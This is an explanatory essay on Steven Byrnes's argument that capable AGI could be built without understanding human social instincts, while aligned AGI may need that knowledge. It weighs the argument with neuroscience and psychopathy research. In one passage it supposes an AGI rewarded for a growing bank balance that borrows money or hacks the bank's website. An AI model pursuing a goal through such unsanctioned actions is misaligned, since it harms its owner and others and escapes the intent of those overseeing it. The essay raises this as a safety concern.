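# Does building AGI, or building aligned AGI, require understanding the brain's social instincts?

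## The claim and the picture of the brain behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could learn and carry out the full range of tasks people can, including long projects without help. Some AI safety researchers think people could build AGI without learning how the brain produces compassion, guilt or the wish for other people's approval. But they think building an AGI that cares about people might require that knowledge. If so, researchers could learn how to make a machine capable years before they learn how to make it kind, and work on the first problem will not solve the second.

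The main proponent is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and focuses on the brain's algorithms. He sets out the view in a fifteen-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). By brain-like AGI he means AGI that uses learning algorithms similar to the brain's, whether engineers copy them from neuroscience or reinvent them. Byrnes thinks it much more likely than not that AGI will be brain-like enough for his arguments to apply. An AGI that grew directly out of today's large language models would need separate treatment. He thinks those models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his summary of the latest revision, he warns against reasoning from one kind of system to the other.

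### Rewards, drives and alignment

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. An AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell is aligned if that is what its designers intended. He distinguishes alignment from safety, which concerns whether the AGI's behaviour leads to what its designers would consider a catastrophe. Here, "aligned AGI" will mostly be used more narrowly, to mean an AGI that cares about people's welfare as an end in itself.

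The source of a machine's motives depends on how it learns. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward in future. The reward function is the rule for calculating that number. In a chess program, it might add one point for a win and subtract one for a loss. With a different reward function and different input, the same learning algorithm becomes good at Go instead. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model of how the world responds to actions, which the system uses to plan.

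Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody in AI has invented yet. Its reward function consists of innate drives, which neuroscientists also call primary rewards. For example, eating when hungry is good and pain is bad. Innate drives differ from goals, such as getting out of debt. No gene contains the concept of debt, so a person develops that goal from innate drives and from learning a lot about money, banks and other people's opinions.

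The same caution applies to the social instincts, the innate drives and reactions toward other people that, on this account, give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness. We shouldn't expect one circuit for each English word. When Byrnes writes of a drive related to altruism, he means whatever innate circuitry leads people to sometimes find helping others rewarding in itself, not the dictionary concept of altruism.

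### Two subsystems

The argument relies on Byrnes's division of the brain into regions that start with useful contents and regions that have to acquire them.

The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He claims that these regions learn from scratch. The genome sets their learning rules and overall wiring plan, but their billions or trillions of adjustable values (probably the strengths of connections between neurons) start out random. Early in life, their output is useless to the animal and may be no more than a twitch. Everything a person knows about faces, words, money or other minds accumulates there within one lifetime.

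The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its workings directly. Byrnes compares them to "business logic", the software engineering term for code that directly implements a particular real-world requirement, such as a tax rule. The brain's version is a collection of species-specific rules for staying alive and reproducing. Some of these rules work without learning. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, as when a bird dives, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. This makes sense when a single mistake could kill the animal before it had learned anything.

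The Steering Subsystem's other job, which gives it its name, is to send training signals, above all reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes illustrates this by comparing squirrels with humans. On his view, their cortexes are roughly similar learning machines, but they learn different skills, mainly because the two brainstems reward different things. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards winning the regard of others. He calls the example oversimplified, but it shows how rewards determine which skills and desires an animal acquires, even though its learning machinery could become competent at almost anything.

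Getting information from the Learning Subsystem to the Steering Subsystem is harder than the reverse, because the Steering Subsystem cannot simply look up what the cortex knows. It has its own sensory processing, which is cruder than the cortex's. For sight, it relies on the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, while the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex. The Steering Subsystem can respond to blobs, motions, tastes and sounds, but it has no concept of grades, debts, popularity or soy sauce, so some mechanism has to carry that information over from the cortex. Yet reading news about a friend on a screen can make a person feel pity or shame within a second, and any account of the social instincts has to explain how.

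This picture resembles the "triune brain," Paul MacLean's theory from the 1960s and 1970s that the brain has a reptilian core, with a limbic system on top of it and a mammalian cortex on top of that. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but rejects the older theory, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three supposed layers. He also rejects what people often conclude from it, that base urges come from the old parts of the brain and noble aims from the new. In his view, the desire for justice traces back to the Steering Subsystem just as hunger does.

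Others also support this picture. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts the two subsystems and agrees that some of the most relevant insights for AI alignment will come from studying how the steering part trains the learning part. But the picture is still disputed, especially by evolutionary psychologists, who think the cortex has a good deal of innate content.

### How the claim developed

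Byrnes took up neuroscience in 2019 as a way into AI safety, and the question of how social instincts work stumped him from the start. He proposed an answer in a 2024 essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. In a comment on the essay, he says he taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem, and estimates that this took the equivalent of several years of full-time work.

When the series appeared in 2022, Byrnes had the argument but no worked-out account of the circuits. In its thirteenth post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gave examples of the kind of algorithm researchers should look for, but warned explicitly that they were neither complete nor accurate. In the 2024 essay he sketched a specific circuit. He has revised the sketch since, and a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), reached its third version in May 2026. He has also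 presented the ideas to a wider audience, for example in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025).

In January 2026, Byrnes made a large revision to the series, keeping the thesis but changing how he defended it. He added a brief argument for tracing friendship and justice to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and a reply to readers who think that well-behaved chatbots have already solved the problem. He also added "reward function design", the general study of which reward functions produce which motives, to his list of recommended research. He thinks AI researchers have worked hard on how to maximise reward but very little on what the reward should be, and that they still lack the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work.

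Others have since taken up the programme. *Endogenous alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, endorses Byrnes's recent work and approaches it through child-rearing. It points out that praise and punishment work on small children because children already have many instincts that make them teachable.

### The argument in six premises

Spread over fifteen posts and several essays, the argument comes down to six premises.

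1. General intelligence needs few innate ingredients. A large learning system needs some guidance early on, such as a drive toward novelty and perhaps a pull toward human speech and activity, but not much more.
2. Social instincts are not among those ingredients. People whose social feelings differ enormously from the average can still reason, plan and do science.
3. Moral motives depend on social instincts. A mind does not start wanting to treat others well merely because it has become clever enough to understand what that would involve.
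4. Builders will not supply such motives by default. An engineer who wants an AI to make money will write a reward function that refers to a bank balance, because that is the obvious thing to do and, for a while, it works.
5. Supplying them requires knowing how the circuits work. A reward function is a piece of code, and nobody can fill it in by typing the word "compassion".
6. That knowledge is hard to get. The social instincts must somehow respond to concepts that each brain learns for itself and stores without labels, which neuroscientists cannot easily trace back to a circuit in the hypothalamus. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

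The first two premises support the asymmetry's claim about capability, and the other four support its claim about care. The consequences of a false premise depend on which one it is. If the second is false, no mind can become generally intelligent without something like human social feeling. Anyone who builds AGI will then have put that feeling in, intentionally or not, so the fourth premise is false too. If the third is false, intelligence by itself leads to good motives, and the circuits are of interest to neuroscientists but nobody's safety depends on them.

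The sixth premise affects only whether needing the knowledge is a serious problem, not whether builders need it. If a few good laboratories could map the circuits in two years, the asymmetry would be real but fairly harmless. The claim that builders "require" the knowledge therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, which rules out every other way of giving a machine motives that are good for people. Byrnes himself hedges most on this premise.

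### Having the instincts and understanding them

"Needing social instincts" can mean that the machine's reward function must contain drives like the human ones, or that its builders must know how such drives work. People can have these drives without understanding them. Nearly everyone has social instincts, and parents have always raised decent children, without any idea what the hypothalamus does.

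The difference matters because Byrnes describes two broad routes to aligned AGI in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. A social-instinct AGI would have modified versions of human social instincts, and its builders would trust it because they knew the process that formed its values. A controlled AGI would have goals that its designers chose and installed directly, such as obeying a supervisor or completing one task without side effects.

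A controlled AGI could do without social instincts, but understanding them might still help its builders. Byrnes suggests that studying the human circuits could lead to ideas for building a controlled AGI, and that designers might add some human-like instincts to it as an extra safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour.

Byrnes thinks the builders of a social-instinct AGI would need to understand the drives they copy, even though parents can raise children without understanding theirs. Parents know roughly what to expect of a child because they have seen a great many other people. That reasoning would carry over to an AGI only if it fell within the human range in every respect, and it will not. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a skull could hold. Its builders would probably want to leave out some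 human instincts, such as rage, the lust for power and the pleasure people take in a rival's misfortune. They would probably also have an incomplete understanding of the circuitry. Byrnes thinks a realistic hope is to understand the 20 per cent of it that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour.

So the builders would need a second, much harder kind of argument. They would have to start from how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and work out what this altered combination will produce. Byrnes compares the missing knowledge to a whole textbook that nobody has written. On his account, giving an AGI the instincts makes understanding them more pressing, because the builders can no longer look to a population of similar creatures for evidence.

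### What "necessary" could mean

Whether the knowledge is necessary depends on how strictly one takes the word, and the answers come apart.

The strictest version of the claim is that no method can produce aligned AGI unless its builders understand the social instincts. A single workable design that didn't require this understanding would refute it. Byrnes does not go this far. He says that controlled AGI might turn out to be impossible, and notes that nature offers no example to prove it possible, whereas humans do sometimes behave altruistically. But he leaves the question open. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* opposes the claim more firmly, arguing that the motives that keep an AI safe need not be "fully or even especially human-like" and only have to add up to safe behaviour in situations where the AI could actually do something dangerous.

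A narrower claim is that the knowledge is necessary for one route, building social-instinct AGI. This nearly follows from the definition, since builders can hardly reverse-engineer and edit drives they do not understand. An exact, neuron-by-neuron copy of a human hypothalamus and brainstem might supply the drives without that understanding, but its makers would still have no grounds for predicting what the drives would do in a mind so unlike a human one.

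The practical version of the claim is the one that affects what people should do now. It concerns whether any of the routes that might work given unlimited time will be ready, without help from the neuroscience, when brain-like AGI arrives. Byrnes forecasts a superintelligent version in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could be more or less. Arguments from first principles can't settle whether a route will be ready in time, because that depends on how fast several lines of research move relative to one another.

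His own wording fits this practical reading best. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he writes only that a solution "seems useful" for AGI safety and would make a good jumping-off point. In *Two paths forward* he recommends work on both routes, since neither has been shown to be feasible or clearly desirable, and says he is relatively more optimistic about the one that starts from human instincts. By 2026 he had become much more pessimistic about the other. That brings him closer to saying that the knowledge is indispensable in practice, but only because he thinks the alternatives are less promising, and he offers no proof that they must fail.

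## What general intelligence needs from innate circuitry

The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits for hunger, pain, aggression, parenting, salt appetite and many other things. Byrnes thinks an engineer could leave nearly all of these out of an AGI, and this is the first premise of the argument. If it is true, someone could build AGI without understanding most of the Steering Subsystem, including the parts that make people kind.

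### Three kinds of ingredient

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three groups. One contains whatever a learning system needs to become generally intelligent. His candidates, each followed by a question mark, are a drive toward novelty, an attraction to certain things in the environment (people, language, technology), and some signals that help set up the learning machinery. Any AGI will have whatever actually belongs in this group, because a machine without it would never become an AGI.

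A much larger group contains everything else in the human hypothalamus and brainstem, including the social instincts, hunger, disgust, awe, the sense of beauty and the fear of spiders. Byrnes doesn't expect an AGI to have any of these by default. Researchers would first have to figure out exactly how the circuits work, and then persuade the people building AGI to include them.

The remaining drives are ones that no animal has ever had. Programmers can write whatever they like in a reward function, such as a reward for a growing bank balance or for a better solar cell. Premise 4 concerns the danger of these drives. Once the system became competent enough, it could find ways of raising the balance that its owner never had in mind, like borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. He would not be surprised if some invented drives turned out to be very good for safety, but nobody has found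 those yet. Nobody knows how to write the most appealing candidate, a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants.

### Curiosity

Of the candidates for the necessary group, curiosity has the best evidence, some of it from an Atari game. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind built a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. This approach works when pressing buttons at random occasionally scores a point, which gives the system something to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull before scoring anything. Random button presses almost never get that far, so the system learns nothing. An extra reward for reaching situations the system had not seen before helped researchers eventually beat the game. Byrnes refers readers to Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* for the story.

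Curiosity in this sense is a motive, unlike the cortex's constant correction of its own predictions, which goes on whether or not the animal wants to learn anything. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid wrong predictions could spend all day in a dark room, but Byrnes notes that people rarely do.

One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organised rather than from the Steering Subsystem. He replied that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the calculation of reward, and that assigning the connecting circuit to one side or the other is a little arbitrary. The anatomy hardly matters to an engineer, who needs a rule that rewards novelty. AI researchers have already written many such rules.

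But curiosity alone would leave a learner with no direction. Byrnes imagines a system that ignores the physical universe and spends eternity running Rule 110, a tiny computer program that generates endlessly intricate patterns. Or it might find deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and never notice people.

### Attention to faces and speech

This is why Byrnes suspects that a learner also needs something to pull its attention toward people, as human babies seem to have. John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that circuits below the cortex control most of what newborns perceive and do, and Byrnes cites their work as evidence that the brainstem forces a baby's attention onto faces. He thinks something similar happens with speech sounds.

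Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, though, as Byrnes admits in the second post of his series, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026). Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults, partly because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies do it, but popular books report the imitation as settled fact. Even when a behaviour is real, the baby may have learned it. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning probably starts in the womb. Researchers also have to show which part of the brain produces the behaviour. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph claimed in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and that the literature on early childhood often attributes to the cortex what the brainstem does. Their claim would fit Byrnes's picture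 well, but he says he doesn't know which newborn experiments to trust.

A computational model published in 2012 by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, and described in Asterisk, is one example of how a crude innate bias could lead to a sophisticated concept. Their simulated infant starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object that causes the movement is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples from which the system learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so with an innate face detector to locate the eyes, the system can also learn to tell where someone is looking. Other researchers think that following a person's gaze helps a child learn by imitation and understand other minds, so two simple innate detectors may be enough to start a child learning these more complex skills.

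If an AGI does need a pull toward language, Byrnes thinks programmers could easily supply it. They would need a classifier that detects human speech with reasonable accuracy, which is trivial to build with today's tools.

### Setting up the learner

The last candidate is innate control over what signals each part of the brain learns from and how fast it learns. Different parts of the brain's learning machinery can receive different rewards, and some parts learn from other signals, such as errors specific to one kind of prediction. Innate commands can also change how fast a region learns, either during a sensitive period in childhood or from moment to moment. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends its signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. An AGI will have its own architecture, so it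 may need some signals of this sort. Byrnes calls his paragraph on the subject unhelpfully vague, and he says there may be other necessary ingredients he hasn't thought of.

He does think that an AGI may need innate curiosity and directed attention only at the start. An AGI that already knows a great deal about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprising results because it has learned that they lead to better solar cells. It no longer needs a reward for novelty itself, so its programmers could probably turn that reward off. A system that knows nothing can't reason this way, because it doesn't yet know what information is good for. It needs innate drives to make it learn until it does.

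Some researchers think general intelligence also needs a body, because intelligence develops through physical action. Byrnes thinks an AGI will need some way to act, even if it can only call up a book and open it to a certain page. But he doesn't think it needs a whole body, and he gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an Irish author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. If a body or hormones turn out to matter, programmers could provide a virtual body, a robot or simulated hormones.

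### Building a learner and understanding a brain

A short list of drives is little use without a learning system for them to steer. Neuroscientists are very far from understanding the cortex, but Byrnes argues that engineers don't need to understand it in the way a neuroscientist would like to. He compares building brain-like AGI to knowing how to train an image classifier, and understanding the brain completely to explaining every part of the trained network and the physics of the chip. To train the classifier, a programmer chooses a network architecture and a rule for adjusting the connections, and both fit into a small amount of code. To explain the trained network, someone would have to work out what millions of adjusted values are doing, a complexity that no person designed.

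The comparison works only if the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, and "learning from scratch" doesn't guarantee that. By Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch. So he also needs cortical uniformity, the claim that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm with different settings and inputs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He also argues that people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the design of the brain. He finds it hard to see how a huge collection of special-purpose tricks could have enabled people to develop quantum mechanics, which is so unlike anything our ancestors dealt with.

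He also argues from the size of the genome, which has to specify the whole brain with less than a gigabyte of information. This is a loose limit, though. A gigabyte of text would fill hundreds of thousands of pages, and a learning algorithm with even a few thousand pages of indispensable detail would be hard to reverse-engineer.

The limit is a stronger argument against the idea that the genome specifies what the learning regions contain. An adult's cerebellum has around 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome could dictate each of their connections, and he thinks the connections are random on a small scale. If so, the cells that receive these mixtures can't use them until they have learned what each one means. Researchers have found different wiring in genetically identical fruit flies, but Byrnes isn't sure that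 anyone has shown this in vertebrates. Only some areas of the cortex have granule cells of this kind.

If evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker are right to dispute learning from scratch, general intelligence could require many innate ingredients. Other critics say that learning from nothing is computationally hopeless without strong assumptions about what the world is like. Byrnes reasonably replies that ordinary image-recognition networks start from random values and learn well, but their architecture does assume that a pattern can appear anywhere in the image. He accepts that the brain has built-in assumptions of this sort. The remaining dispute is over how many there are, and nobody can count them until someone gets the learning algorithm to work. Byrnes says that reverse-engineering the brain's learning regions might take 5, 20 or 100 years.

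### The volume comparison

Byrnes also draws on brain anatomy. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 77 per cent in certain parrots. The figure is 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. Byrnes concludes that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a massively scaled-up learning system.

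The figures fit that conclusion, but they don't show how little the rest of the brain contributes, because volume is a poor guide to importance. The cerebellum takes up only about 10 per cent of the human brain and contains more than half of its neurons, yet some people live independently and hold a job without one. Volume doesn't measure complexity either. Asterisk cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, since a collection of special-purpose rules needs many kinds of parts, while a learning machine can repeat the same few. But it also means that the smaller part of the brain is more intricate than the rest. Premise 1 requires that most of this intricacy has nothing to do with becoming intelligent, and neither the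 volumes nor the counts of cell types can settle that.

### Hawkins and the cortex on its own

Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex in order to build AI, agrees with Byrnes that engineers can leave out most of the innate circuitry, but he thinks this is good for safety. His book *A Thousand Brains* divides the brain into an "old brain", the source of our urges, and a neocortex that learns a model of the world. Hawkins says this model has no goals or values of its own, so an AGI built like the neocortex, without the old brain, would be as clever as a person and have no wish to dominate or harm anyone. He therefore argues against the idea that AGI could cause a catastrophe.

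Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Engineers will attach some kind of Steering Subsystem to get an AGI to do anything in particular, and Hawkins says little about what goes into it. Leaving out rage and jealousy removes some dangers but doesn't make the replacement safe, because a drive unrelated to the old brain, such as one to increase a bank balance, could still end in disaster.

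Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the model in the neocortex and hopes that we will overcome the old brain and build a better future. But a model with no goals can't hope for anything. Byrnes thinks this hope also comes from innate drives.

One reader of the series objected that if a cortex by itself is safe, then perhaps the plan *should* be to build something close to that and direct it in some un-biological way, such as with written prompts. This is roughly how people use language models.

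### The case that AI needs neuroscience

Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, accepts the two subsystems but disagrees with Byrnes about where human ability comes from. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he says the brain's "secret sauce" is in its reward functions. Byrnes uses the same phrase for the cortex in *Foom & Doom 1*.

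Marblestone gives the history behind his case in Asterisk. Early deep learning borrowed from the brain. DeepMind's Atari-playing system copied the way the hippocampus replays past experience, and it learned from a signal much like the one dopamine neurons carry. Later work borrowed less. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton described what he called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with huge amounts of computing power beat hand-crafted detail, whether or not the detail comes from the brain. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes very little from the brain.

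Marblestone doesn't dispute that history. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected the signals a system learns from. Evolution could not rely on survival as the reward, because an animal that fails to survive can't learn from the failure. Instead, it produced many intermediate rewards for things like play and exploration, whose benefits come years later. Some of these rewards are subtle. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to its tutor's song. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the bird performs what it already knows.

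If rewards like these explain how people learn so much from so little, then premise 1 is too optimistic, and much of the Steering Subsystem belongs in the necessary group. Companies would then have a commercial reason to study the circuits that Byrnes wants studied for safety, which would narrow the asymmetry. However, a reward can speed up learning without being necessary for it, and Sutton's lesson suggests that engineers can often make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power. The rewards that speed up learning may also differ from those that make people kind.

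Other calls for AI to learn from neuroscience are less relevant to this premise than they seem. Byrnes complains that Tony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) discusses the balance between learning and innateness for the brain as a whole, and leaves out the possibility that the cortex relies almost entirely on learning and the brainstem hardly at all. Evidence that animals are born with a lot of useful behaviour doesn't count against Byrnes, who would expect it to come from the brainstem.

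### Language models

Engineers built language models without any account of the hypothalamus, and the models have become steadily more capable since. This is the best practical evidence that developers can build capable machines without waiting for neuroscience. The models didn't even need the short list of drives, such as curiosity and attention to human language. A language model doesn't choose what to read during its main training, so it doesn't need curiosity, and it doesn't need a drive to attend to human language because its developers supply the text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical proofs and computer code, and no animal has a drive like the reward for passing such a check.

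But people with social instincts wrote the training text. They wrote about promises, grudges, reputations and other people's feelings because they cared about them, and they built science by teaching and arguing with one another. A model that learns to continue this text learns from what human drives produced without having those drives. So its success doesn't show whether a system could become generally intelligent from scratch with only a few simple rewards, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI.

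Byrnes also relies on this distinction. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, from January 2026, he points out that people invented language and science from scratch, and claims that language models couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained it. A commenter on an earlier essay had answered a similar claim with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel. They put artificial agents with random starting values and no language in their training data into a shared environment, and the agents began to use symbols whose meanings the researchers could interpret. The result suggests that the beginnings of communication don't require elaborate innate circuitry, though the agents were not language models and a few shared symbols are much simpler than a human language.

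In the same January post, Byrnes denies that language models are AGI. His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He said that the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short". Hardly any individual person could pass this test either, though Byrnes also has groups of people in mind. The length of task that models can handle also keeps growing. In June 2026 he clarified that his view doesn't depend on progress stopping, since language models might or might not keep getting better at some things. He compared them with chess engines, which get much stronger with every version and still won't take over the world. He expects language models will always be bad at certain important things, including the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He has never published a full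 case for this and says he doesn't plan to.

If Byrnes is wrong and language models do become AGI, that AGI will have needed even less innate circuitry than premise 1 allows, although it will have needed an enormous amount of human writing. If he is right, language models are missing something, which he thinks is in the learning algorithm of the cortex. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thinks that language models already do roughly what the cortex does, and expects their biggest gaps to come from lacking anything like the regions beneath it. If the commenter is right, engineers may have to learn much more about the steering circuits before they can build AGI.

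## Whether social instincts are part of general intelligence

Premise 2 is that a system could lack the social instincts and still be an AGI. The evidence for this comes mostly from people whose social feelings are unusual.

### People with unusual social drives

Byrnes says that people whose social drives differ from the average, and from one another's, can still have general intelligence. His main example is what he calls high-functioning sociopaths. He says he has known a couple of them very well, and that they understood language, mathematics, technology and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they could, he argues, nobody would hesitate to call it AGI. His other examples are people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as S.M., who has lost her amygdala, a brain structure that contributes to fear.

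He therefore finds it very hard to believe that any aspect of the social instincts is essential for general intelligence, and isn't sure they even help. He guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists, but gives no figures.

Neurologists often reason this way, inferring that if a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the second can't depend on the first. This holds only if the first ability is really gone and the second is intact, and observing two acquaintances can't establish either. Psychologists have looked for a link between psychopathy and intelligence in tens of thousands of people, and those studies are a better starting point.

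### Psychopathy and intelligence tests

Psychopathy is a cluster of fairly stable traits, including callousness, lack of remorse, lack of empathy, deceitfulness, grandiosity and impulsivity. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley included "good intelligence" in the first formal criteria for it, which he wrote in 1941. According to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, he thought the typical psychopath was cleverer than the average person. Films and novels took up the idea, and Hannibal Lecter is the usual example.

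Two meta-analyses found almost no correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to other people). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 separate samples with 10,313 participants, nearly all from the United States and Canada. It compared the hypothesis that clever people are more exploitative because they can get away with it with the hypothesis that less clever people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by better means. The data fitted neither. The average correlations between the three traits and intelligence lay between −0.05 and 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A later and larger meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* by Michels, identified 143 studies. Its correlations ranged from −0.06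 to 0.08, according to the website Clearer Thinking.

O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, and so left out many of the people with the most extreme traits. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) included such people in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*. Across 94 studies covering 46,784 people, some of them in prisons and clinics, they found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and overall psychopathy.

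The overall score mixes traits that matter for premise 2 with traits that don't, such as a taste for risk, so Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also looked at its parts. The interpersonal part, which includes charm and manipulation, had a correlation of 0.14 with intelligence, while the affective part, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, had a correlation of −0.16. Combined, the two parts showed no relation to intelligence (0.01). These figures come from far fewer studies than the overall one, and the results varied a good deal from study to study.

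The −0.16 fits Byrnes's view least well, because the affective traits come closest to a weakness in the drives behind compassion and guilt. It doesn't seem to be due to chance. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) used data from a study that had followed boys from a working-class part of London since the 1960s. It compared test scores at age 8 with psychopathy ratings at age 48 for 292 of them. Boys with lower scores tended to become slightly more callous men. Few of the men had high psychopathy ratings, though, so the study provides little evidence about extreme cases.

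But the relation is weak even if the −0.16 is accurate. If both traits follow a bell curve and the relation is linear, people more callous than about 98 per cent of the population would have an average IQ of about 95, and more than a third of them would score above 100. If general intelligence depended on compassion, people this callous should do far worse. Premise 2 only requires that some people be both very callous and very capable, and correlations this weak leave room for plenty of them, even if callous people are slightly less intelligent on average.

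An intelligence test may also measure less than "general intelligence" means in a discussion of AGI. The definition here includes carrying out long projects without help, while an intelligence test is a set of short problems chosen by someone else. The standard checklist for psychopathy includes a lack of long-term planning or goals, so a person with psychopathy could do well on the test and badly at the kind of work Byrnes thinks separates AGI from today's language models. Psychologists usually group poor planning with impulsivity and treat it as distinct from callousness, so a person can be callous and still plan well. Byrnes's acquaintances, with their elaborate plans, would be examples. But the meta-analyses can't show how common such people are, because their studies measured test scores and not whether people finished long projects.

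### S.M., autism and schizophrenia

S.M. has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that damaged both of her amygdalas. Her scores on intelligence tests are in the normal range. In 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues tried to frighten her with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and a series of horror films, but she showed no fear. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports that she also could not identify fear in photographs of faces or draw a frightened face, though she managed happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. It also reports that people with damage to both amygdalas rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than other people do.

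Byrnes describes S.M. as more or less lacking negative social emotions, but other accounts suggest that her loss is narrower. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a review of amygdala research, reports that her anger and happiness are largely preserved. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that she displays a normal range of emotion around other people.

Byrnes's own picture of the brain raises a bigger problem with using her case. He puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem and the social instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which her disease spared. On his theory, S.M. has lost one of the parts that learn when to trigger an innate reaction, but she still has the reaction. This reading fits a 2013 experiment in which Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other patients with the same damage to breathe air containing a lot of carbon dioxide, and all three panicked. So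 S.M. shows that a person can be intelligent with a badly disrupted emotional life, but her case is weak evidence about what happens to intelligence when the social drives themselves are missing.

Her case also isn't fully independent of the evidence from psychopathy. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares the two conditions and finds similar deficits in both, including a weaker startle response to threats, poor learning about things that predict pain, and trouble recognising fear in faces. Both cases may partly be evidence that intelligence doesn't require much fear, which few people would dispute.

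Autism and schizophrenia support Byrnes's argument less than his list suggests. Many autistic people are very intelligent, and many find it hard to read other people's expressions and intentions. But that difficulty doesn't imply a lack of care for others, and plenty of autistic people care a great deal. A substantial minority also have an intellectual disability. Schizophrenia tends to impair memory and attention, so it doesn't show what happens when only social drives are altered. Both conditions are evidence that people can be generally intelligent without the usual pattern of social feeling and attention, but they don't show that people can do without social drives.

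### Weaker drives and missing drives

Byrnes admits that nobody on the list lacks social instincts altogether. The sociopaths he knew were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and an interest in people is a social drive of some kind. He suspects that everyone has much the same underlying circuits but that the strength of each drive varies, and that in some people a drive may be so weak that it is effectively absent.

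Research on psychopathy supports the idea that these differences are a matter of degree. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues note that statistical studies treat psychopathy as a scale that includes everyone and find no separate category of psychopaths. A high score means that someone has less of certain feelings than most people, not necessarily that they have none. The traits also don't always occur together. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), another meta-analysis, found that different dimensions of psychopathy relate differently to cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Two people with the same score may therefore lack different things.

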